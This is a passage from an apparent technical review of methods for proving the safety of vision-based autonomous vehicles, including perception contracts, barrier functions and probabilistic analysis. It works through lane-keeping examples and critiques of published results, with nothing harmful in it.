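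Ma and colleagues use N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, so the square root is 0.030. Even if every sampled start passes, this guarantees only that at least 97% of starts are safe.

In return, the method starts from single points instead of grid cells, and the number of points doesn't depend on the number of state variables. The drone example has seven state variables, so a grid with 100 divisions per variable would have 10^14 cells.

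They also train the controller to be easier to verify. The training penalises wide bounds on how far the vehicle can drift, uses difficult starting states more often, and gradually raises the number of steps the bounds have to cover.

For lane following in CARLA, Ma and colleagues trained the generator on 20,000 images from several towns and weather conditions. It produces greyscale images of 8 × 16 pixels from the state and ten latent variables. A run is safe if the car stays within 1 m of the lane's centre. They then repeated the experiment with a physical one-tenth-scale race car in a miniature city, after adjusting the CARLA generator with 400 hand-labelled photographs. In both settings, their controller had higher guaranteed probabilities of safety than controllers from three other safe-training methods. They plot these probabilities against the number of steps but don't give numerical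 values.

The miniature city is the only example with a real camera, so the assumption about ε matters most there. To check it, Ma and colleagues searched for the latent values that best reproduce each test image, and found the average error fell quickly as they raised the number of latent variables from 2 to 64. But the theorem depends on the largest error over all states and environments, and an average over test images doesn't bound that. If sunlight through a window produces a single picture that no latent value can match to within ε, the assumption is false and the guarantee no longer follows.

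## How much perception error can a control loop tolerate?

Every method so far needs some description of the images the camera can produce. But the images affect the vehicle only through the estimate, and many wrong estimates still lead to harmless commands. We can therefore ignore the images and ask which estimation errors leave the vehicle safe. This question involves only a few numbers, however large the network is.

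Take a vehicle at a distance x from the centre of its lane, positive on one side and negative on the other. Perception reports x + e, where e now stands for the perception error and not for the environment. At each step the controller moves the vehicle back by half the reported distance:

next x = x − 0.5(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.5e

The vehicle is safe while |x| ≤ 1. If the error stays between −1 and 1, the next |x| is at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so a vehicle that starts safe stays safe. This is the largest single bound that is safe for all states, because a larger error can make a vehicle at x = 1 unsafe. An error of −1.1, for example, moves it to 1.05.

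### One bound for every state

The loop's tolerance for an error of 1 helps only if the network's error stays below 1, and a network can be badly wrong in places unlike its training data. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by designing a controller that keeps the vehicle close to the training data.

They assume that the equations of motion are linear and known, and that the image depends only on the state, so the light never changes. Let R₀ be the largest error at the training points, and S the most that the error can grow per unit of distance from a training point. Then

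error ≤ R₀ + S · distance

The distance depends in turn on the error, because a misled controller steers the vehicle off its path:

distance ≤ D₀ + Φ · error

Here D₀ is how far from the training data the vehicle would be with perfect perception, and Φ is the largest displacement that errors of size 1 can cause. Putting the second inequality into the first gives

error ≤ (R₀ + S · D₀) / (1 − S · Φ)

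as long as S · Φ is below 1 and the vehicle stays within the radius for which S is valid. (The printed theorem omits the S in front of D₀, which makes the bound too small when S is greater than 1. The formula here follows from the paper's own two inequalities.)

In the lane example Φ is 1, because a constant error e makes the vehicle settle at x = −e. With invented values of R₀ = 0.1, D₀ = 0.2 and S = 0.5, the error stays below 0.4 and the vehicle stays within 0.6 of the training data. With S = 0.9 the formula allows an error of 2.8, which is far more than the loop tolerates. At S = 1 there is no bound. For example, the earlier network that reports "on the centre line" for every image has an error of −x, which grows in size by 1 per unit of distance, and the controller never corrects anything. Dean and colleagues prove that for one class of systems the condition S · Φ < 1 is necessary as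 well as sufficient.

The experiments used a simulated vehicle following a fixed path in CARLA and a network trained on about 30,000 images of 800 × 600 pixels. Over 200 runs, the robust controllers kept the vehicle near the training data, while standard controllers, designed without the inequality, let the vehicle drift away from that data until perception failed.

The weak point of the guarantee is S, the bound on how quickly perception error can grow away from a training point. Dean and colleagues estimate S by sampling densely around each training point, taking the steepest slope they find, and adding a margin. The margin is large enough only if the error is smooth between the samples. The proof about the loop therefore depends on a measured property of the network.

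Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, allow nonlinear dynamics and apply the error bound while the vehicle is moving. A barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The vehicle stays safe if h never falls faster than α(h), an allowance that shrinks to zero at the edge. Since the controller knows only an estimate of the state, it has to leave a margin:

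rate of change of h ≥ −α(h) + ε · (a + b · ‖u‖)

Both sides of the inequality use the estimated state. ε bounds the error, u is the command, and a and b measure how quickly the terms of the condition change from one state to another. The margin grows with the size of the command, because a strong command can do more harm if the estimate of the vehicle's position is wrong. At each moment, an optimiser considers the commands that satisfy the inequality and picks the one closest to the desired command. Dean, Taylor and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth controller that always satisfies the inequality keeps the vehicle in the safe set.

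The method was tested on a simulated Segway watched by a fixed camera, with a perception model learned from 800 labelled images. A standard barrier controller left the safe set, while one with a margin for errors up to ε = 0.2 stayed inside. The theorem doesn't quite cover that run, because the largest error was 0.201 and controllers in such systems often include a slack term that lets them violate the inequality slightly when no command satisfies it.

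The same paper also calculates how much error is tolerable at each state. More error is tolerable where commands strongly affect h, or where the vehicle is already moving towards safety by itself. In *VISION-SLS* (2026), the error bound also varies with the state, and the method plans the path and the controller together. In one test, the planned path detours through a well-lit area, where perception is more accurate. The guarantee still requires that the true error never exceeds the bound.

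### Errors on the safe side

A bound on the size of the error ignores its direction, which often matters more. In the lane example, the next position is safe if |0.5x − 0.5e| ≤ 1, and solving this for e gives

x − 2 ≤ e ≤ x + 2

| True position x | Tolerable errors | Tolerable estimates |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 to 1 | −4 to 0 |
| 0 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| 1 | −1 to 3 | 0 to 4 |

At the right-hand edge, perception can overstate the distance from the centre line by up to 3, because the controller then just steers back harder, but it can understate the distance by only 1. An estimate there is safe if it is on the correct side of the centre line and no more than four times the true distance. The tolerable errors span a range of 4 at every state, while the single bound |e| ≤ 1 allows a range of 2, so it rejects half of them.

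A single error bound has to cover the network's worst error anywhere, and the loop has to tolerate that error in its most sensitive state, even if the network never makes its worst error there. This matters because a network's accuracy varies from one situation to another, as we saw with the taxiing aircraft. Mitra and colleagues write that a uniform bound works in fairly constant surroundings and becomes too restrictive as the surroundings vary more.

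### Perception contracts

A perception contract replaces the single bound with a relation M(s, ŝ) between the true state s and the estimate ŝ. In the lane example, M holds whenever ŝ lies between 2x − 2 and 2x + 2. The safety argument also needs an invariant I that contains no bad state, here |x| ≤ 1. Mitra and colleagues divide the work into two conditions:

- Correctness: for every s in I and every ŝ that satisfies M(s, ŝ), the next state f(s, C(ŝ)) is also in I.
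- Conformance: for every s in I and every environment in the operational design domain, the estimate that the real perception module produces satisfies M(s, ŝ).

If both conditions hold, a vehicle that starts in I never leaves it. The proof is by induction. While the vehicle is in I, conformance ensures that the estimate is within the contract, and correctness then ensures that the next state is in I.

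*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general version that allows for quantities perception doesn't report, such as speed or the wetness of the road. An estimate is acceptable only if it is harmless for every value of these quantities that the invariant permits. The theorem also requires a model of the vehicle and its surroundings that includes every motion the real vehicle can make.

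Correctness contains no pixels and no network, so engineers can prove it with the tools they already use for ordinary control software. How generous the contract can be depends on the invariant, however. Suppose we ask for more than safety in the lane example and require that the vehicle never moves further from the centre line, |next x| ≤ |x|. For positive x the tolerable errors are then

−x ≤ e ≤ 3x

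At x = 1 nothing has changed. At x = 0.1 the estimate may be at most 0.1 too low, and on the centre line it must be perfect, which no camera can achieve. The requirement therefore leaves no usable contract where the vehicle is in least danger, even though it sounds safer. Requiring |next x| ≤ max(|x|, ρ) instead fixes this by allowing small increases in |x| near the centre. With ρ = 0.1, errors of up to 0.2 on the centre line still meet this requirement.

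### The largest safe ball

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, built an early form of contract for a simulated Polaris GEM e2. This small electric car drives at 2.8 m/s in a lane 4 m wide. Its perception module uses LaneNet, a published lane-detection network that reads 512 × 256 pixel colour images. Other software then fits curves to the detected lane markings and uses them to compute the car's distance from the lane's centre and its heading relative to the lane. This perception system is much more realistic than the networks in the previous two sections, and the proof doesn't require analysing it.

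Hsieh and colleagues divided the states within 1.2 m of the centre and 15° of the lane's direction into 40, 80 or 160 cells. In each cell, a linear regression on simulated images predicts the typical estimate from the true state, which accounts for any consistent bias in LaneNet. An optimiser then finds the estimate closest to that prediction that would break the invariant for some state in the cell. The contract accepts every estimate closer to the prediction than this one, so it is the largest safe ball around the prediction. Correctness holds by construction, but they also proved it for the controller's C code with CBMC, a program that checks software for errors. Computing all the balls took 5 to 23 minutes.

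Safety requirements alone determine the size of each ball, so LaneNet's estimates are not guaranteed to fall inside it. Hsieh and colleagues measured the fraction that do, which they call precision, using at least 300 images per cell from roads with two, four and six lanes in daylight and at dawn. With the finest grid, precision was above 90% in several cells. It improved with smaller cells and when they tested only on two-lane roads.

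Two groups of cells had a precision near zero. One was around the lane's centre because, as in the example, the invariant required that a combined measure of distance and heading error never increase. When Hsieh and colleagues required only that this measure stay below 1.27, the problem at the centre disappeared. The other group, at the lane's edges with the car pointing outward, remained because the car really is unsafe there. A second system, a farm robot that drives between rows of corn or tobacco with a different network and controller, showed almost the same pattern.

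With 300 images, we can be 90% confident that the true fraction for a cell is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one. This margin applies to each cell separately, and by our calculation it would have to be about 11 points to cover all 160 cells at once. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the precision as a probability that the car is safe. They drew their test images evenly from each cell, but a car on the road is in some states far more often than others.

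### Learning contracts from counterexamples

A ball is a crude shape for a contract because it extends equally in every direction. In the lane example, the tolerable errors at the edge run from −1 to 3, but a ball centered on an accurate estimate could cover only −1 to 1. Astorga and colleagues therefore learn contracts as decision trees, which compare sums and differences of the true and estimated values with fixed numbers.

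The method starts with pairs of true states and estimates, each labelled by whether acting on the estimate preserves the invariant. A learner builds a decision tree that classifies every pair correctly. A solver then searches all the pairs the tree accepts, including those outside the data, for one where acting on the estimate breaks the invariant. If it finds one, the method adds that pair to the data as a negative example and the learner builds a new tree. If it finds none, the tree is a correct contract that accepts every pair in the data labelled as preserving the invariant.

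One learned contract covers a car that is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre and pointing back towards it by about 6° to 9°. It sets no limit on how much too far left LaneNet can estimate the car to be, provided the heading estimate isn't off by more than 0.132 radians in the harmful direction. It tightly limits errors in the opposite direction, which would delay the return to the centre. This is the same asymmetry as in the lane example, but found automatically and for two variables at once.

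Astorga and colleagues used 24,144 simulated images for the car and 7,733 for the farm robot, and divided the car's states into 40 regions and the robot's into 25. For testing, they recorded 800 new runs of the car, with at least 400 images each, and 400 of the robot, with at least 200 images each. In the table, a region is clean if every training image preserved the invariant and mixed if some did not. The strict invariant uses ρ = 0 and the relaxed one ρ = 1. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the contracts classify correctly.

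| System and invariant | Contract uses | Contracts found, clean regions | Contracts found, mixed regions | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, strict | errors only | 18 of 22 | 13 of 18 | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| Car, strict | states and estimates | 19 of 22 | 12 of 18 | 91.6% | 53.6% |
| Car, relaxed | errors only | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 99.9% | 79.6% |
| Car, relaxed | states and estimates | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 | 99.9% | 88.6% |
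| Robot, relaxed | errors only | 14 of 14 | 4 of 11 | 100% | 83.3% |
| Robot, relaxed | states and estimates | 14 of 14 | 11 of 11 | 100% | 99.5% |

(The car drives at a constant 2.8 m/s here. When it could drive at any speed from 2.5 to 3.0 m/s, the contracts that use states and estimates covered all 40 regions.)

Relaxing the invariant turns eight mixed regions of the car into clean ones. The trees also fit the data much better than the balls of the earlier method. In the car's clean regions, the balls include 95% of the harmless training estimates on average, and the trees include practically all of them. In the mixed regions, the balls include only about half. The trees take roughly 95 seconds per region, compared with 5 for the balls.

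Astorga and colleagues call the accuracy in the table "precision", but it is a different quantity from the one Hsieh and colleagues measured. A dangerous estimate that falls outside the contract counts as correctly classified. The robot's 99.5% in mixed regions therefore means that the contracts separate harmless estimates from dangerous ones well, but it doesn't measure how often the network produces dangerous ones. The theorem applies only if every estimate falls inside the contract. In clean regions, the accuracy is probably close to the share of estimates that do. Even so, at 20 images a second, a share of 99.9% would mean an estimate outside the contract about every 50 seconds. Most of these would be harmless, since a contract can be stricter than necessary, but the proof no longer applies once one occurs.

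Conformance is already known to fail in the mixed regions, because the training data contains images that break the invariant. The contracts for those regions describe what a better network would have to do.

Two smaller gaps concern correctness. Because of rounding and approximated trigonometry, the solver sometimes returned only pairs that the contract had already excluded. Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract in these cases, but acknowledge that they haven't strictly proved it. The second gap is that the relaxed invariant combines distance in metres and heading in radians into one number and allows it to reach 1, so a car on the centre line could turn 40° (0.7 radians) away from its lane without violating the invariant. The regions cover only headings up to 15°, so a complete proof would have to show that the car never turns further than that, or extend the contracts to larger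 angles.

### Why conformance is tested

A network verifier can't check a perception contract without an input specification, which here is the set of all images that the camera can take from a given state. The contract doesn't provide that set, because it refers only to the true state and the estimate. Mitra and colleagues therefore stress that a perception contract isn't an input-output property of the network.

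A verifier can check conformance if a surrogate replaces the camera. It would bound the network's estimates over all the images that a geometric model or a generator produces from one cell, then compare those bounds with the contract. A proof would cover only the surrogate, leaving the same open question about the real camera as before. This approach would still have an advantage over the closed-loop proofs of the previous section, because each cell needs only one pass through the network and errors can't build up from step to step.

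Astorga and colleagues instead rely on testing in places where extra sensors can measure the true state. Hsieh and colleagues say that proving their approximation covers the real perception module is at least as hard as verifying the network, and that the unknown influence of the environment adds to the difficulty. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) builds on perception contracts and still validates conformance on data.

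Separating the proof from the conformance test is still useful. Engineers prove once that the system is correct with any network that meets the contract, so a new network needs only a new conformance test. The estimate from each test image either satisfies the contract or doesn't, so engineers can detect a problem without waiting for a crash. Because the results depend on the light and weather in the test images, engineers can also use contracts to look for conditions in which a vehicle is safe.

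### Adjusting the controller to the errors

Perception contracts assume a fixed controller, whereas *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (Ghosh, Pant and colleagues, 2019) changes the controller until it can tolerate the errors that perception actually makes.

One method starts with a simple error model, which assigns a set of possible estimates to each true state, and searches for controller settings that are safe for all of them. A tool called VerifAI then runs the real perception module in a simulator and looks for a scene in which the vehicle fails. A program groups the errors that the model missed in the failed runs into clusters, fits a linear model to each cluster and adds the results to the error model. The search for controller settings then starts again. The error model becomes detailed only where errors cause failures, so it can stay small.

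A poster of the same title by Ghosh, Ravanbakhsh and Seshia describes two examples. In the lane-keeping example, the controller multiplies the heading and the distance from the lane's centre by separate gains. The first gains, −0.5 and −0.8 respectively, failed. In the fifth round the method arrived at −3.93 and −0.63. These give much more weight to the heading, which came from accurate sensors, whereas the camera's distance estimate was poor.

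In the second example, a car has to brake for traffic cones that a neural network detects around a broken-down vehicle. VerifAI easily found failures in the first round. In the second round it found only a few, all with a broken-down vehicle of nearly the same colour as the cones. The controller learned to slow down when it first detected a cone and to use the measured distance only at close range. VerifAI found no failures in the third round.

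The process stops when VerifAI finds no failures of the controller within a fixed number of attempts. The guarantee against the error model is stronger than passing this search, but the model covers only errors found in failed runs.

### The weakest assumption

A contract may reject estimates that would have been harmless. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* by computing the weakest assumption, a condition that a perception module satisfies if and only if the complete system is safe.

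This exactness requires a finite model, in which the vehicle's positions, the estimates and the commands each take finitely many values. Suppose an aircraft can be on the left, in the centre or on the right of a taxiway. The controller moves it one place to the right if perception reports "left", moves it one place to the left if perception reports "right", and keeps it where it is if perception reports "centre". The only dangerous reports are "left" when the aircraft is on the right and "right" when it is on the left, so the weakest assumption rules out these two and allows all others, including any report when the aircraft is in the centre.

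For larger systems, an algorithm does this automatically. It combines the controller and the dynamics with a model of the safety property that has an error state, then works backwards from that state. It rules out any report that would lead to an error once the aircraft has moved. It can't rule out the movement itself, because perception doesn't control the aircraft's true position. The result is a small state machine that accepts exactly the safe sequences of true positions and reports. Păsăreanu and colleagues first check that the system is safe with perfect perception, which separates faults in the controller from faults in perception.

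Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the method to an aircraft that taxis by camera and found that the assumptions were small enough for people to understand. Developers can extract rules from these assumptions for training and testing a network. As with contracts, proving that the network and its camera satisfy the assumptions is infeasible, so the researchers propose monitoring the network's outputs during operation instead.

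A monitor can't normally observe the true position, so they also derive a stricter assumption about the reports alone. In the small aircraft example above, if the aircraft might start in any of the three places, a first report of "left" could be correct, or it could be wrong and send the aircraft off the right-hand edge. The monitor can't distinguish these cases from the reports alone. The assumption therefore permits only repeated reports of "centre", and it rejects even a perfect perception module as soon as it correctly reports an aircraft on the left.

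## In which conditions does a perception contract hold?

The contracts in the previous section apply to conditions chosen in advance, such as two-lane roads in daylight. Engineers can also let the conditions vary and search for a set in which the vehicle is provably safe. This set is a candidate for the operational design domain.

The vehicle in the earlier lane example tolerates any perception error up to 1. Suppose that fog of density g, on a scale from 0 to 1, causes errors of up to 0.2 + 2g (an invented formula). Over the whole range of fog, the error can reach 2.2, so the proof fails. It fails again with fog up to 0.5, where the error can reach 1.2. With fog up to 0.25, the error is at most 0.7, so the proof succeeds and the search stops. But the vehicle is safe up to g = 0.4, so this kind of search can discard harmless conditions.

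### Fit, check, shrink, repeat

In practice nobody has a formula for the error. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, therefore fit the contract to data:

1. Draw states and conditions at random and record perception's estimate for each.
2. Fit a ball of acceptable estimates for every true state. One regression predicts the typical estimate, which is the ball's centre. A second one finds a radius that covers a chosen share of the recorded estimates, such as 91%.
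3. Compute the reachable set of a vehicle whose perception may return any estimate in the ball.
4. If this set always meets the safety requirement, stop. If part of it doesn't, split the starting states, remove the conditions in which perception was least accurate, and start again. If at some moment the whole set violates the requirement, report a counterexample.

The data determine the size of the ball before the safety check, unlike in Hsieh and colleagues' method. Mitra and colleagues add that the shrinking step should always keep at least one nominal condition in which the system works, because otherwise the search may never succeed.

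The number of samples depends on how precisely engineers want to know the conformance, which here means the share of estimates inside the contract. To know it to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, they need

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, n is about 34,500.

### Landing in changing light

Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. Their simulation, unlike Santa Cruz and Shoukry's geometric model, runs a prototype's perception code on rendered images. A neural network finds keypoints on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft begins its approach 2.3 km from touchdown at a height of 120 m and descends at 3° and 10 m/s. It must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway, or abandon the landing.

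The two conditions that varied were ambient light, from 0.2 to 1.2 on the simulator's scale (1.0 is nominal), and the sun's angle to the runway, from about −6° to 34°. The aircraft started within a 10 m by 10 m area, at a height of 118 to 122 m. After 12 rounds of refinement, Verse, a software library for computing reachable sets, showed that the aircraft stays in the boxes whenever perception satisfies the contract.

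The remaining conditions form an irregular shape. As expected, the search removed many conditions with light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed a region near nominal light with the sun at 14° to 23°, where glare hides the runway's keypoints. At the same sun angles, light levels of 0.4 to 0.6 were acceptable because the sun made up for the dim surroundings. An engineer who tested light and sun angle separately could easily have missed both effects.

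Li and colleagues show these conditions on a map but don't say what fraction of the original range they cover. In a separate test, six rounds of removal left 62,638 of 80,000 samples, or 78%. If six more rounds removed the same proportion, about 61% would remain, though this is only a rough estimate.

They also applied the method to a quadcopter with 12 state variables that flies through a series of gates, in a simulator built from photographs of their laboratory. Its perception system tracks many position estimates and gives more weight to those that match the camera image. Fog and light varied, and the proof took 23 rounds. The perception system was so sensitive that they required only 70% conformance.

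| | Landing | Drone racing |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance asked for | 90% | 70% |
| Conformance of the fitted contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance along simulated runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe runs in the remaining conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Safe runs in the removed conditions | 2 of 10 | 1 of 20 |

The last two rows are good evidence that the search finds the right conditions, but weaker evidence of safety, because 30 safe landings out of 30 could occur even if the failure rate were nearly 10%.

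The proof assumes 100% conformance, but in 30 simulated landings, an average of 14 of the roughly 1,000 estimates per landing fell outside the contract. One landing left the computed reachable set, though it stayed in the boxes. The fitted contract's conformance may also be slightly overstated, because the formula for n applies to a contract fixed before the samples are drawn, and Li and colleagues fitted theirs to the same samples. With 40,000 samples the difference is probably small, and checking the contract on fresh samples would remove it.

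When the aircraft could start at any height from 100 to 140 m, the search returned a counterexample instead of a proof. All 30 simulated landings from those starting states violated the requirement. The conditions in this counterexample include the nominal ones, so poor light can't be the only cause.

### A proof that the aircraft returns to its path

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, prove a different property of a similar landing system. They use a Lyapunov function V, a single number that measures how far the aircraft is from where it should be. If V keeps falling until the aircraft is close to its intended path, the aircraft must eventually get there. Their function is

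V = ½ · (distance from the path)² + 5 · (sum of 1 − cos a over the three angle errors a)

Three of the six state variables describe position and three describe orientation. The camera estimates only the position, since gyroscopes measure the orientation. V has to fall by at least 0.001 per second at every state outside the target region, for every estimate that the contract allows there.

To check this, the method divides the states into small cells and uses CROWN to compute an upper bound on V's rate of change in each one. If the bound is zero or positive in any cell outside the target region, the method shrinks the set of conditions, fits a new contract and tries again.

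Li and colleagues found conditions that pass this check in two sets of images. One set came from a simulator, with the same ranges of light and sun as before. The other came from Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with light levels from 0.6 to 1 and snow levels from 0 to 0.4. In both sets, the region of safe conditions was again irregular, so a separate range for each factor wouldn't describe it.

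The target region is V ≤ 6.48, chosen to keep the aircraft within 3.6 m of its path (3.6²/2 = 6.48). An aircraft exactly on its path with its nose turned 107° away also meets this limit, so the requirement needs a separate limit on orientation. The condition on V guarantees a decrease of only 0.001 per second. An aircraft 10 m off its path has V = 50, which at that rate would take about 12 hours to fall to 6.48, while the approach lasts less than four minutes. The aircraft presumably returns much faster, but the condition doesn't prove that it returns before touchdown. The 2023 proof does, because its boxes apply at specific times.

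### Why a contract can't sound an alarm

Mitra and colleagues point out that a vehicle can't use the finished contract to raise an alarm whenever an estimate falls outside it. The check would compare the estimate with the true state, which the vehicle doesn't know.

In the lane example, the contract accepts estimates from 2x − 2 to 2x + 2, where x is the true position. Suppose the estimate is 3, so the controller moves the vehicle back by half of that, or 1.5. If x is 0.8, the estimate is within the contract and the vehicle ends up safely at −0.7. If x is 0, the same estimate is outside the contract and the vehicle ends up at −1.5, beyond the lane's edge.

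An inverse perception contract starts from the estimate and returns every true state that is compatible with it:

M⁻¹(ŝ) = { s : M(s, ŝ) holds }

For a report of 3, the inverse contract returns the positions from 0.5 to 2.5, of which 0.5 to 1 lie in the lane. The controller can then choose a command that is safe for all of them. For a report of 5, it returns the positions from 1.5 to 3.5, which all lie outside the lane, so if the vehicle has been in its lane so far, the controller can detect that something is wrong. But if the true position is 0 and perception reports 3, the inverse contract returns a set that excludes the true position, without any warning. The inverse contract depends on conformance just as much as the original contract does.

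### A drone that measures again

*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) tests a learned perception contract on a real quadcopter that had to land on a pad. The drone got its own position from a motion capture system but had to locate the pad by camera. A small network took the drone's state and the estimated pad position, and returned an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. Training penalised ellipsoids that missed the true position, and also large ones, because an ellipsoid that fills the whole room always contains the pad but is useless for landing.

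The drone lands only if the ellipsoid fits in a box of 10 × 10 × 5 cm. Otherwise it flies towards the ellipsoid, stops at its surface and measures again. With the network trained on 5,000 samples, the drone landed safely in all ten trials, with the pad in a different place each time. A version that always used its first measurement failed in nine of ten. The trials don't show whether a simpler rule, such as always measuring a second time from close up, would have done as well. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a new measurement isn't necessarily more accurate, so the drone is not guaranteed to land.

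The pad had a printed marker that standard software recognises, so this perception module wasn't learned. Most of its error came from the camera images lagging behind the motion capture data.

On new flights, the ellipsoid missed the true position in 0.19% of measurements. (Sun and colleagues give the size of each test as about 300 measurements, where a single miss would already be 0.33%, so one of these figures must be off.) They also prove an upper limit on the miss rate:

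miss rate ≤ training loss + (12L/α) · √(p/N) + ε

Here p is the number of weights in the network, N the number of samples, L a measure of how sensitive the ellipsoid test is to the weights, and α a training setting. The network has more than 8,000 weights, so the middle term is over 15 times L/α. Unless L/α is very small, the formula's upper bound on the miss rate is above 1 and therefore doesn't restrict it. The evidence for this contract therefore comes from the test flights.

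### Acting on the riskiest possibility

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, which appeared online in September 2026, applies the same idea to a car that keeps its lane and its distance from the car ahead. An earlier draft had already circulated, and Miao's master's thesis, *Safe Autonomy*, describes the same method and result. YOLO and LaneNet estimate the car's position in the lane, its heading and the distance ahead. A Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, then returns a different possible true state each time it runs, and many runs give a set of states. The controller acts as if the riskiest state in the set were the true one.

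Miao, Darir and Mitra prove that this keeps the car safe under two assumptions. The true state must always be in the set, and any command that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The second assumption is reasonable for braking, because braking hard enough for a near obstacle is also enough for a distant one. It fails for steering if the risk is the distance from the lane's centre, as in the paper's example. A sharp left turn helps a car at the right-hand edge of the lane but endangers one nearly as far to the left of the centre. In practice most sets probably lie on one side of the centre, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover even those.

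The researchers tested 54 simulated scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the two networks, only the nine scenarios in clear weather were safe. The other 45, in fog, rain or darkness that the researchers had deliberately made extreme, ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of these 45 (73%) safe. Those runs took on average only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so much slower driving does not explain the improvement.

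Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to moments when the true state was outside the set. That probably isn't the whole explanation. The true state fell outside the set 8.8% of the time on test data, so many of the 33 successful runs must have contained such moments too. The controller also made a large difference. The correction recovered all 15 unsafe scenarios with one steering method, 12 of 15 with the second and 6 of 15 with the third, although all three used the same perception and inverse contract.

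### Conditions that nobody varied

These contracts cover only the conditions that someone thought to vary. The 2023 landing map has two axes, light and sun. Li and colleagues mention a similar analysis for fog and rain, but a wet runway, worn markings or a dirty lens would each need another axis. With ten divisions per factor, two factors give 100 combinations and eight give 100 million. Random sampling can still measure the average conformance over all of them, but an average of 90% could mean that perception is reliable in nine-tenths of the conditions and always wrong in the rest.

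The drone experiment shows how much an omitted factor can raise the miss rate. Sun and colleagues collected their training data with a single setting of the camera's image buffer. When they raised the setting from 1 to 5, which delayed the images further, the miss rate rose from 0.19% to 11.05%, even though the room and the light had not changed. An expert listing weather conditions would probably not have thought to include the buffer setting.

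Miao and colleagues say their method assumes that experts in the field name the factors that matter most. Li and colleagues concede that the 2023 guarantees make sense only if images in operation come from the same distribution as the samples. Mitra and colleagues suggest combining plentiful simulated data with a small amount of labelled real-world data. That would help with conditions that occur in the real data, but a small set may not include rare ones.

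Boeing had planned to try the approach on an experimental aircraft in 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*. Dragos Margineantu, Boeing's AI chief technologist, said that "most errors happen when we do things that we think we know," and he expected the uncertainty in the engineers' own estimates to be among the biggest challenges.

### Can the vehicle tell that it has left them?

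Even a complete map of safe conditions is useful only if the vehicle can determine which conditions it is in. An aircraft can calculate the sun's angle from the time, its position and its heading. Ambient light is harder to determine, because someone must first establish how a light meter's readings correspond to the simulator's scale of 0.2 to 1.2.

Mitra and colleagues accept that a vehicle must be able to monitor whether it is inside its operational design domain, and that it can't measure every relevant quantity accurately. They point to a method by Torfah and colleagues for learning a monitor that predicts, from observable quantities alone, whether the vehicle is about to leave the domain. The method has worked in demonstrations of driving, taxiing and landing. But because the monitor is learned from data, its error rate becomes part of the safety argument.

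The Bayesian network in the cruise control system estimates the weather as well as the car's state, but the correction method discards the weather estimate. The network would have little information for monitoring the weather, since its only inputs are perception's three estimates and not the image. Miao and colleagues plan to use inverse contracts to find conditions that could lead to accidents.

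Other researchers try to recognise unfamiliar inputs without naming the condition that caused them. The controller in *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2026) computes how uncertain perception is about readings unlike its training data and adapts to that uncertainty while the vehicle is moving. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, 2022) bounds the perception error only in a trusted region near the training data. A planner can use this region to keep a vehicle close to familiar positions, but it can't control whether the weather is familiar.

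## What can be proved if perception errors are random?

If perception errors are random, engineers can calculate how likely the vehicle is to fail. This helps when a network sometimes makes dangerous errors, because a perception contract or a weakest assumption then gives no guarantee. Many errors are dangerous only if several occur in a row, so a vehicle with an imperfect network may still fail very rarely.

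The calculation needs a probability for every possible error. Most methods take these probabilities from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network reports each class for each true class. Developers usually have one already, since it is a standard way to evaluate a classifier.

### From error counts to a Markov chain

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* applies this idea to Boeing's TaxiNet, using 11,108 images that Boeing supplied. The researchers sort the network's outputs into three classes for heading and five for position. These are the counts for heading:

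| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

The first row contains 7,035 images. Dividing its counts by this total gives probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021, so an aircraft that points straight ahead appears to be heading left almost a third of the time. In general, if n(s, ŝ) is the number of images with true state s and estimate ŝ, then

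α(s, ŝ) = n(s, ŝ) / (sum of n(s, ŝ′) over all estimates ŝ′)

The map α replaces the camera and the network together. Its size depends on the number of classes, not the number of network parameters, so the method works for a network of any size. For simplicity, the model treats errors in heading and position as independent.

The next step joins α to the controller C and the dynamics f:

probability of moving from s to s′ = sum of α(s, ŝ) over every ŝ for which f(s, C(ŝ)) = s′

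The result is a Markov chain, a set of states in which the probability of moving to each next state is fixed and depends only on the current state. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) had already given an algorithm for building such a chain from a confusion matrix. A probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM, then computes the probability that the chain reaches a failure state, accounting for all possible runs.

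### Three moves to the edge
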